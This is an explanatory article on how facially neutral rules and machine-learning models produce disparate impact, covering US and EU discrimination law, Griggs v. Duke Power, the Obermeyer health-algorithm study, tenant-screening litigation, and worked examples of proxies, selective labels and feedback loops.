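# Detecting disparate impact from facially neutral rules in automated decision systems

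## What a facially neutral rule is and when its effects count as discrimination

A facially neutral rule is a criterion, score or cut-off that does not mention a protected attribute, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Employers, lenders, landlords and public agencies have long used such rules, such as requiring a minimum height, a school diploma or two years at the same address. Many of these rules now run inside software that sorts job applications, approves loans, screens tenants or selects benefit claims for investigation. A facially neutral rule is the same for everyone but can still exclude one group far more often than another. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and some statutes make it unlawful if the organisation cannot justify the rule. The European and British counterpart is indirect discrimination.

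Suppose an employer's recruitment software rejects every applicant who has spent six months or more out of paid work in the past three years. The software has no field for sex. Of the 400 women and 600 men who apply, 120 women and 60 men have such a gap, because more of the women have taken time out to look after children or ageing parents. The software therefore passes 280 women and 540 men. The selection rate, the share of a group's candidates who receive the favourable decision, is 70 per cent for women and 90 per cent for men. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.78.

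The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary. The rule penalises a trait that is more common in one group, so it disadvantages that group more. The effect is the same whether the employer believes that skills decline when unused or a former manager set the filter years ago for reasons nobody remembers. It can occur even if nobody at the firm ever thought about women. Sociologists, philosophers and courts have disagreed about whether the result counts as discrimination.

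### Institutional and structural discrimination

The phrase "institutional racism" dates from *Black Power* (Ture and Hamilton, 1967), which distinguished it from individual racism, the overt acts of particular people. (Kwame Ture was then known as Stokely Carmichael.) Ture and Hamilton took examples of both from Birmingham, Alabama. They classed the bombing of a Black church as individual racism, and the deaths of five hundred Black babies each year from lack of proper food, shelter and medical care as institutional racism. Institutional racism draws much less condemnation, they wrote, because it "originates in the operation of established and respected forces in the society".

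Ture and Hamilton's account of institutional racism is only partly a theory of neutral rules. They defined racism as basing decisions on race for the purpose of subordinating a racial group, and they held that its institutional form relies on anti-Black attitudes throughout society. They would not have counted an unequal effect alone as racism.

In *Discrimination Comes in Many Forms*, the sociologist Fred Pincus (2000) distinguishes institutional from structural discrimination by intent. Institutional discrimination covers policies that an institution's leaders intend to harm a minority group. Examples include the segregation laws of the American South and the Shoney's restaurant chain's unwritten policy of keeping Black workers out of jobs that involved meeting customers. Structural discrimination covers policies that are neutral in intent but harmful in effect. A bank that looks only at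 creditworthiness will still turn down more Black and Hispanic applicants because their incomes are lower on average. An employer that lays off its newest workers first will lose more minority workers if they were the last to be hired. Pincus thought reformers should respond to the two kinds differently. Shame and moral argument may work on people who intend harm, but they won't work on a bank that doesn't, so the argument there has to be about whether the policy's goals are worth its negative effects.

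Other writers use "institutional" and "structural" differently. Howard Community College's textbook chapter *Discrimination* counts practices that seem racially neutral but have a discriminatory effect as institutional discrimination, so the layoff rule that Pincus calls structural is institutional under its definition. In Britain, William Macpherson's 1999 report on the murder of Stephen Lawrence defined institutional racism as an organisation's collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin, and included thoughtlessness and ignorance among its causes. Some sociologists ignore intent and distinguish disadvantage that arises inside one organisation from disadvantage that arises from the way several organisations interact.

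For automated systems, classifying discrimination by where it arises is more workable than classifying it by intent, since a firm that buys a scoring product from a vendor may have no intent about its details. Institutional discrimination is the disadvantage produced by an organisation's ordinary rules and procedures, whatever its staff intend. Structural discrimination is the disadvantage produced by many institutions and past conditions acting together. The employment-gap filter involves both. The filter is the employer's own rule, and the employer can remove it. But more women than men have gaps because of the price of childcare, the terms of parental leave and the habits of households, which no single employer controls.

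### The dispute over unintended effects

Pincus acknowledges that many scholars would not call race-neutral or gender-neutral behaviour discrimination at all. They argue that to discriminate against women is to treat them worse because they are women, whereas the filter rejects anyone with a gap, man or woman. The word also carries blame. Lawrence Blum observes in his chapter *Racial Discrimination and Color Blindness* that an allegation of racial discrimination is among the most common forms of moral criticism in matters of race. Using the same word for a seniority list and for Shoney's hiring policy therefore either condemns the list unfairly or makes the policy seem less serious. Groups also differ, for many reasons, on almost any measure an organisation might use, so if a difference in results were enough, almost every criterion would count as discriminatory. The economist Thomas Sowell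 has made a related point about evidence, that inferring discrimination from a disparity in outcomes is a fallacy.

People on the other side start from the person the rule excludes, who loses the same job whether the employer disliked women or never considered them. They add that intent is easy to hide. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes masking, in which a company that wants to reject applicants of a certain ethnicity does so by postcode. From outside, its rule looks exactly like an innocent one. A neutral rule can also extend the effects of past exclusion. If a firm refused to hire Black workers for decades and now lays off its newest employees first, the Black workers it finally hired are more likely to lose their jobs. Finally, people can wrong somebody without being hostile. A manager who knows that a filter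 removes women at three times the rate of men, cannot say what it is for, and keeps it anyway is open to criticism, though the fault may be closer to negligence than to malice.

Whether a neutral rule's effects count as discrimination depends largely on whether the wrong in discrimination lies in the decision-maker's reasons or in what happens to the people affected. The philosopher D. C. Matthew allows for both by distinguishing institutions that are racist in their constitutive features from those that are racist in their negative effects. One can also hold that an unintended effect is unjust but should not be called discrimination. The disagreement is then partly about wording, but the word matters because blame and compensation tend to depend on it.

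Legislatures and courts have generally defined discrimination by both a criterion's effects and whether it serves a purpose. The objection that every criterion has unequal effects is strong against a definition based on effects alone, but much weaker against one that also includes purpose.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the European terms

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which concerns practices that are neutral in form but fall more harshly on one group and lack a sufficient justification. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact does not have to prove a motive. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, a finding of disparate treatment can lead to damages that are not available for disparate impact, according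 to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025).

Software can commit either kind of discrimination. In the 1980s an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to sort applications as human selectors had in earlier years. To match their choices closely, the employee gave applicants one negative weighting for being female and another for being non-Caucasian. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount the case from the findings of Britain's Commission for Racial Equality, which concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. A program with those weights is not facially neutral, and the problem could be seen without studying its effects. If the program had reached similar results through, say, the applicant's place of schooling, someone would have had to measure the results to notice the disparity.

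European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar definition, with an exception for rules that are a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The directive defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin and does not mention intent. Its definition is therefore broader than those in summaries for general readers, such as EBSCO's *Direct vs. indirect discrimination*, which describe direct discrimination as overt and intentional.

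Under both the American and European definitions, a neutral rule discriminates when it burdens one group more than another without justification. The definitions differ in at least two ways that matter for measurement. The directive's phrase "would put" allows a claim about a disadvantage that a rule is liable to cause, whereas an American plaintiff normally has to show a disparity that has already occurred. European courts also consider whether a gentler rule would suffice when they decide whether the rule is necessary, while American law makes this a separate step.

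### Griggs v. Duke Power

The American doctrine comes from a dispute at a power station in Eden, North Carolina. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Griswold, Leonard and colleagues, 1970), which urged the Supreme Court to take the case, gives the fullest contemporary account of the facts. Until the mid-1960s, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River station only in the Labor Department, where the best jobs paid less than the worst jobs in the four all-white operating departments. In 1956 according to the brief (1955 according to the North Carolina History Project's *Griggs v. Duke Power*), the company began to require a high school diploma of new workers in every department except Labor. When it gave up formal segregation, it extended the requirement to workers transferring out of Labor.

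In July 1965, the month Title VII took effect, the company added two commercial aptitude tests for new employees, the Wonderlic (intended to measure general intelligence) and the Bennett (intended to measure mechanical comprehension). From September, existing workers without a diploma could qualify for a transfer by passing both. The company set the pass marks at the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed the tests that were supposed to substitute for a diploma. Thirteen Black employees sued in October 1966.

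Griswold and colleagues used the 1960 census to show the effect of the diploma rule. Among men over 25, 34.6 per cent of whites had completed twelve years of school, against 12.8 per cent of non-whites, a ratio of 0.37. These are national figures for a whole generation, and a present-day analyst would ask instead for a count of who applied at Eden. But the gap is so wide that the choice of population could hardly have reversed the finding.

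The company had little evidence to justify its requirements. Its own expert conceded that the tests were not designed to measure the ability to do particular jobs. The company accepted them as a substitute for a diploma, assuming that schooling provides the ability and judgment the work needs. But white employees without a diploma had performed satisfactorily and won promotion to senior posts in the favoured departments, which weakens the argument that the work required one.

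The company won most of the case in the lower courts. The court of appeals gave relief to Black workers hired before the diploma rule existed, because white workers hired at the same time had never had to meet it. For those hired later, the majority ruled for the company because it found that the company had applied its requirements to both races alike and without a racial purpose. The statute lets employers use a professionally developed ability test so long as it is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". The majority took this to protect any such test adopted without a discriminatory motive. Griswold and colleagues replied that Congress would not have put "used" beside "intended" unless it also cared about effects. The text supports either reading. Garrow (2014), in *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, shows that even well-informed observers in 1964 were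 unsure how courts would apply the statute.

On 8 March 1971, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the workers in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". If statistics show that a hiring criterion excludes far more people of one race, the employer has to prove that it is connected to doing the job well, which Duke Power had not done.

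*Griggs* is a less clear example of a neutral rule than its reputation suggests. The company had openly segregated its workforce until shortly before the lawsuit, and it introduced the new tests in the month when segregation became illegal. That timing could suggest an intent to discriminate. But the Court based its decision on the tests' effects and whether they were related to the job, so the case also applies to a recruitment filter whose author has no history of discrimination.

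### The three-step test

Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, two years after a Supreme Court decision weakened it. The provision, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, divides the burden of proof between the two sides.

1. The complaining party must point to a specific practice of the employer and prove that it produces a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
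2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by demonstrating that there is an alternative practice, which the employer refuses to adopt. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative: another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

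The Congressional Research Service illustrates the sequence with a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. Applicants show that the rule excludes far more women than men. The employer answers that workers have to reach the shelves, and the applicants point out that it could buy step stools instead.

At the first step, the plaintiff has to identify the practice and show that it causes a substantial difference between groups; an imbalance in the workforce is not enough. In employment, regulators generally look for a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most selected group's, and the women in the example above, at 78 per cent, fall just under that threshold. Under the statute, if a plaintiff can show that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception is important for software,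 because an employment-gap filter is easy to isolate but a model that combines two hundred inputs into a single number may not be.

At the second step, "business necessity" means more than convenience, though the firm need not show that it would collapse without the rule. The employer with the gap filter would want evidence that people with recent gaps do the job worse, and a plausible story about stale skills would probably not be enough. Under the statute, business necessity is not a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. A firm that adopted the filter to keep women out could not defend it by proving that it also predicts performance.

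At the third step, the applicants could propose replacing the filter with an alternative such as a short skills test. The employer is liable at this step only if it refuses, so a firm that adopts a workable alternative when one is proposed is in a much better position. The wording also gives organisations a reason to look for alternatives before anyone sues.

Courts and agencies have applied versions of the same reasoning to lending, housing and age discrimination, with variations in what counts as a justification.

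### The constitutional rule

A plaintiff who claims discrimination under the US Constitution must prove a discriminatory purpose, not just a disparate effect. In 1970 two Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police department challenged its entrance exam, a vocabulary and reading test known as Test 21, which Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of white applicants. The court of appeals applied the reasoning of *Griggs* and held that, without proof that the test measured job performance, the disparity was enough to violate the Constitution. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Washington v. Davis* (1976).

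A rule's effects can still be evidence of discriminatory purpose. When officials have kept Black citizens off juries almost entirely, for example, a court may infer purpose from the pattern because no other explanation is credible. But knowing that a rule will harm a group is not enough to show purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court explained that lawmakers must have chosen a course because of its adverse effects on a group and not merely in spite of them, and few automated rules would be found discriminatory under that test.

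Liability for disparate impact therefore depends on statutes, which makes it easier to remove than a constitutional right. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and critics including Morenoff (2026) doubt that the text of Title VII can support the doctrine.

### Terms for describing an automated decision

Applying the three-step test to software requires more exact terms than "rule" and "effect". Some automated decisions follow rules that a person wrote, like the employment-gap filter. Others come from machine learning, in which a program finds correlations in past records and builds a predictive model from them. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a spam filter. A developer collects a million emails, 60 per cent of which people have marked as spam, and the program finds which characteristics are correlated with the mark, such as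 length, certain words, spelling mistakes and the sender. Past records used this way are called training data.

Each characteristic that the model takes in is a feature. The outcome it learns to predict is the target variable, here whether a human would call a message spam, and the recorded value for one message or person is the label. For a new case the model produces a score, often a probability, such as a 5 per cent chance that a borrower will fail to repay. Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. For example, a bank may choose to lend only where the predicted risk is below 5 per cent. The decision pipeline is the whole sequence from collecting data through training and scoring to the final decision, and a neutral-looking rule can enter at any point along it.

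The remaining terms describe how decisions compare with outcomes. In the example of the 400 women and 600 men, let the target variable be whether a person would perform well in the job after a year. The base rate is the share of a group in which that outcome occurs. We assume that it is 60 per cent for both sexes and that a gap in employment is unrelated to performance. A false negative is a person the filter rejects who would have performed well, and a false positive is a person it lets through who would not have.

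| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Would perform well (base rate) | 240 (60%) | 360 (60%) |
| Passed by the filter (selection rate) | 280 (70%) | 540 (90%) |
| False negatives, and their share of those who would perform well | 72 (30%) | 36 (10%) |
| False positives, and their share of those who would not | 112 (70%) | 216 (90%) |

The filter rejects 30 per cent of the capable women and 10 per cent of the capable men. It also accepts a larger share of the unsuitable men than of the unsuitable women, so both kinds of error favour men, although the two groups are equally good at the job. If gaps predicted poor performance, a larger share of those rejected would have done badly in the job, and the employer would have some basis for a defence at the second step.

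No real employer could fill in this table, because nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed. "Positive" and "negative" refer to what the model predicts, which may be good or bad news for the person concerned. For example, a false positive in hiring usually benefits the applicant, but in a system that looks for benefit fraud, it puts an honest claimant under investigation.

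## How data, targets and cut-offs produce unequal outcomes

Employers can read the rules they write by hand, but not always the ones software derives from past records. With derived rules, a gap between groups can come from choices that nobody thought of as rules, such as which outcome to predict or whose records to collect. The analysis of these choices goes back to *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article on how decisions based on data can discriminate unintentionally.

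In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst summarized for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, how automated decisions can produce unequal outcomes. A developer has to turn a vague aim into something measurable, find examples for the program to learn from, and describe each person by a limited set of facts. Any of these steps can put a group at a disadvantage, and ordinary variables can act as proxies for a protected attribute. The cut-off can also widen a gap between groups, and the resulting decisions shape the data the next model learns from.

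### The choice of target variable

An employer who wants software to find "good" workers must first choose how to measure "good", such as by sales, supervisors' ratings or years of unbroken service. People can reasonably disagree about which measure is best, and each favours different applicants. Suppose the employer with the employment-gap filter replaced it with a model that predicts whether an applicant will complete three years of unbroken service. Women who had taken leave to look after children would appear in the data as failures, however well they had worked. Barocas and Selbst argue that developers must consider such effects when they define the target, because the effects are hard to avoid afterwards.

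The best evidence on target variables comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many organisations use commercial software to predict who will need the most care. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. They had data that outside researchers almost never get: the tool's inputs, scores and target variable, and the patients' later health.

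The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications, procedures and costs, to give each patient a risk score for the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

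Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients. To estimate how many places this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

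The cause was the target variable. The software predicted each patient's cost, which its makers treated as a measure of how much care the patient would need. Its cost predictions were fair to both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, inflexible jobs and childcare, and to distrust and unequal treatment in the clinic.

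Predicting cost was defensible because the programmes exist partly to save money, sicker people cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice mattered by training three new models that differed only in their target. None of them used race. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

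| Target variable | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is the best at finding what its developers trained it to find, so checking accuracy against cost will make cost look like the right target. The models differ only moderately in accuracy, but the Black share of the selected patients almost doubles between the first and the last.

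The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index that combined cost and health, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The count may miss some of the remaining error because it includes only diagnosed conditions, and people who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses.

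Doctors' judgment did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If patients had been drawn at random from each score band, in the same numbers as the doctors enrolled, 18.3 per cent would have been Black. Choosing the patients in each band with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

### Labels that record past decisions

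In hiring, the label a model learns to predict is often somebody's opinion, such as a manager's rating or a decision to interview. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions will also score such graduates lower. If managers have rated disabled workers below colleagues who perform equally well, a model trained on those ratings will predict poor performance from disabled applicants, because the ratings are its only information about who was good at the job.

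The admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School shows how a model fitted to biased decisions can pass its tests. Its developer hoped to remove inconsistencies between selectors, and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90 to 95 per cent with the selection panel's gradings. *A Blot on the Profession*, a medical journal's editorial on the case, stresses that the program only reflected the bias already in the system. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening, and as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or origin. This program was not facially neutral, but a neutral model fitted to the same gradings would be tested the same way, so close agreement with biased selectors would count as success.

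An employer that uses a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) to pick out the strongest applications doesn't have to choose a target variable or supply any records of its own, so an auditor has no column of labels to inspect. The ranking depends on associations in text that people wrote for other purposes, and on the ratings people gave the model's answers during training. Either can introduce old assumptions about who suits which job.

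Algorithms now screen job applications before any person assesses the candidate (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*), and some rejected applicants have sued. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 American lawsuits, complaints and enforcement actions over algorithms in use. In one of them, *Mobley v. Workday*, which was still pending in May 2025, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tool discriminates by race, age or disability. A pattern of rejections may support that claim, but an outsider can't tell from rejections alone whether the target, the labels or something else caused the pattern.

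### Samples that leave people out

Accurate labels can still mislead a program if some groups are underrepresented in the data. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer with few older workers in some role. If the older workers who excel there have different credentials from the younger ones who excel, the program will learn to favor the younger workers' credentials, because most of its examples are younger workers.

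Suppose a firm trains a model to predict job performance from its records of 900 younger and 100 older employees. The model uses whether a person holds a recent certificate, but not their age. Half of the younger employees hold the certificate. Among younger employees, 80 per cent of those with the certificate perform well, compared with 40 per cent of those without it. Only 10 of the older employees hold it, and 70 per cent of older employees perform well with or without it. Among all employees without a certificate, 180 of 450 younger and 63 of 90 older employees perform well, which is 243 out of 540, or 45 per cent. The model therefore estimates that an older applicant without a certificate has a 45 per cent chance of performing well, when the true figure is 70 per cent.

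If the firm had records of 500 employees of each kind, the same calculation would give 59 per cent. A fuller sample removes only part of the error, because the certificate still means different things in the two groups and the model cannot distinguish between the groups.

When a system makes more mistakes about some groups, a lack of data on those groups is often suspected. The actions that Chien and colleagues reviewed include the Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which ended in a settlement. The commission alleged that the chain's facial recognition system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. Too few such faces in the training images or poor photographs of the people the stores were looking for could explain this, but we can't tell which from the allegation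 alone.

Decision-makers' own choices also create gaps in the data. A bank can observe repayment only on the loans it makes, and an employer can observe performance only for the people it hires. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the following invented example, a bank has been stricter with group B than with group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
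| Approved | 400 | 200 |
| Repaid | 360 (90% of those approved) | 180 (90% of those approved) |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 100 | 300 |
| Share of all applicants who would repay | between 72% and 92% | between 36% and 96% |

The lower end of each range assumes that none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and the upper end that all of them would. The bank's records are consistent with group B being much less creditworthy than group A, or slightly more creditworthy. A model trained on the approved loans can't distinguish between these possibilities. The only members of group B in its training data are those who met the stricter standard, so the data may contain little information about the group's typical applicant.

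A bank also sees only some of its mistakes. When a borrower defaults, the bank learns that it should have refused the loan, but when it rejects an applicant who would have repaid, it doesn't find out. A bank that overestimates a group's risk of default may therefore never collect the repayment data that would correct the estimate.

### Features that are missing or tell less about one group

A model can only distinguish people by the data it has about them, and that data may describe one group in more detail than another. Barocas and Selbst use the example of employers who rely on the reputation of an applicant's university. Reputation is a weak indicator of skill, but it is free to check, while better information may exist but costs money to collect. Members of some protected groups are less likely to attend famous universities, so employers who look only at reputation will overlook more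 of the capable applicants from those groups.

Which group is harmed depends on the cut-off. A bank might have two groups of 100 loan applicants, each made up of 50 people with a 95 per cent chance of repaying and 50 with a 65 per cent chance. The bank has long credit records for the first group and can tell the two kinds of applicant apart. It has almost no records for the second, so its model gives all 100 people the group's average of 80 per cent. If the bank lends only above 90 per cent, it will approve 50 people in the first group and nobody in the second, although the groups are equally creditworthy. If it lends above 75 per cent, it will approve 50 in the first and all 100 in the second. Missing information therefore hurts a group most where places are scarce or standards are high.

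*Louis v. SafeRent* concerned a tenant-screening score that allegedly left out an important fact, the applicant's housing voucher. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a voucher, a public rent subsidy for low-income tenants. It covered about 69 per cent of her rent, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Amended Complaint* (2022). The management company used a score from SafeRent Solutions. The minimum for acceptance was 443 on a scale from 200 to 800, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and Louis scored below it. She sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid on time or early for 16 years. The management company's reply, quoted in Fortune (2024), began "We do not accept appeals".

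Louis and another Black applicant, Monica Douglas, sued in May 2022. The score relied heavily on credit history and eviction records, and the plaintiffs alleged that it counted debts unrelated to renting and ignored vouchers. For an applicant like Louis, ignoring the voucher leaves out the strongest point in her favour. If the rent were $2,000 a month, a 69 per cent voucher would leave her $620 to pay, yet the score would give her old debts as much weight as those of a tenant paying the full rent.

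The omission affects voucher holders of every race, so the claim of racial disparity also depended on credit history. Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs in *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al.*, cites Urban Institute median credit scores for October 2021 of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. These figures make a racial gap in SafeRent's scores likely but don't measure it, because they cover consumers in general and ordinary credit scores.

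SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, did not apply to it. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley rejected that argument and let the case continue, holding that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a disparate impact. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case: Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* (2025), SafeRent then settled and agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for rejected applicants. It also agreed that for at least five years it would not use its score to recommend that landlords "approve" or "decline" a voucher holder, unless civil rights experts had validated the model.

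The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts specified in its *Final Approval Order* (2024) that the settlement was not an admission of liability. No court decided whether the scores had an unlawful effect, and the case is better evidence of how a missing feature can do harm than of how much harm it did here.

Prisoners in New York made a similar complaint about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. According to Chien and colleagues, the prisoners alleged that the tool ignored the maturity and rehabilitation an inmate had shown, and so reduced younger inmates' chances of release. That case also ended in a settlement.

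### A single cut-off applied to different distributions

When two groups' scores differ, for whatever reason, the cut-off determines how much the difference affects their outcomes. Given the median credit scores above, a landlord who requires a score of 650 will reject more than half of a typical set of Black consumers, but fewer than half of the Hispanic and white ones. Raising the requirement to 700 would also exclude more than half of the Hispanic consumers.

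A stricter cut-off usually produces a lower impact ratio. Suppose scores in two groups are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 100. The average is 700 in group A and 650 in group B, so the two distributions overlap a great deal.

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 |
| 700 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 800 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 |
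| 900 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 |

The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because the upper end of a bell curve thins out quickly, and group B's curve thins out at lower scores. With the same model and applicants, the ratio would just meet the 80 per cent benchmark at a cut-off of 600 and be far below it at 700. An employer with a thousand applicants for ten jobs has to choose near the top of the range, where a modest difference in average scores has its largest relative effect.

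A difference in scores may come from any of the faults described above, or it may be accurate because past conditions have left one group with lower savings or fewer of the qualifications a job requires. Barocas and Selbst distinguish models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good", which predict correctly and so reproduce existing inequality. They expect disparate impact law to deal more easily with inaccurate models, because an employer will struggle to show that a faulty prediction is related to the job. An accurate model of a trait that matters to the work is much more likely to survive a legal challenge, however unequal its results.

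### Decisions that become new data

Many organisations retrain their models on the results of earlier decisions, which can turn a small initial difference into a large one. For example, an agency might look for benefit fraud in two districts, North and South, where 10 per cent of claimants in each district break the rules. Inspectors choose claimants at random within each district and catch every offence among those they inspect. For historical reasons, the agency starts with 600 inspections in North and 400 in South. After each round, its software moves 100 inspections to the district with more recorded offences.

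| Round | Inspections, North | Inspections, South | Offences recorded, North | Offences recorded, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 |

By the third round North has four times as many recorded offences as South, which seems to confirm the software's forecast that North is the place to look, although nobody's behaviour has changed. If North's residents mostly belong to one ethnic group, many more honest members of that group now face an investigation, with 720 in the third round compared with 180 honest people in South.

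Whether the disparity grows depends on the rule for moving inspections. If the software had divided inspections in proportion to recorded offences, each round would have repeated the original split of 600 and 400, and the disparity would have lasted indefinitely without growing. Under either rule, the rate of offences per inspection stays at 10 per cent in both districts, so it is not misleading in the way the count of offences is.

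Obermeyer and colleagues make the same point about predictive policing, where the software forecasts recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. Insurance may be another case. In a lawsuit listed by Chien and colleagues, homeowners in the Midwest allege that State Farm's claims-processing algorithms predicted more fraud from Black policyholders and so subjected them to greater scrutiny. If the label is fraud that the insurer's own investigators have found, closer checks on Black policyholders would add to the recorded fraud among them even if they cheated no more often than anyone else, and that record could then lead to more scrutiny.

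## How ordinary variables stand in for group membership

Organisations often delete fields for race and sex before training a model, a practice researchers call fairness through unawareness. The model can still produce any of these disparities by using other variables that carry much of the same information. Where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods, for example, a postcode is good evidence of ethnicity. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan gives two other examples: a lending algorithm that rejects people who went to a particular high school, and a promotion algorithm that penalises paternity leave.

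Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, removed sex from a set of census records and trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to predict who earned more than $50,000. They treated this prediction as a decision to grant a loan. The tree's first question was about relationship status, a variable whose possible values included "husband" and "wife".

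The bank could delete relationship status too, but other proxies would remain. Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model links shopping at certain retailers or holding accounts at certain banks to a higher rate of default. These facts predict default partly because they correlate with race. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that if the outcome differs between groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference.

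### Simple and complex proxies

A simple proxy is one variable, such as relationship status, that indicates group membership. A complex proxy is a set of variables that together indicate it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company discovering that 90 per cent of people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin.

A complex proxy may combine variables that individually reveal nothing about group membership. Suppose a river divides each of two equally large towns. In Ashby, the minority lives north of the river and the majority south of it, while in Barton the positions are reversed. Half the residents of each town belong to the minority, and so do half the people on each side of the river. Neither the town nor the side of the river alone helps predict a person's group, but together they identify it with certainty. An analyst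 who checks variables one at a time would approve both, but a decision tree could separate the groups by splitting on town and then on side of the river.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. A model with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs of variables and more than 1.3 million sets of three.

### Variables that predict only through the group

Proxies also differ in why they predict the outcome. In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 past borrowers from two neighbourhoods, and group B lives mostly in one of them, East. The table gives default rates under two assumptions.

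| | Group A, East | Group B, East | Group A, West | Group B, West | All of East | All of West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Default depends on group | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| Default depends on neighbourhood | 15% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% |

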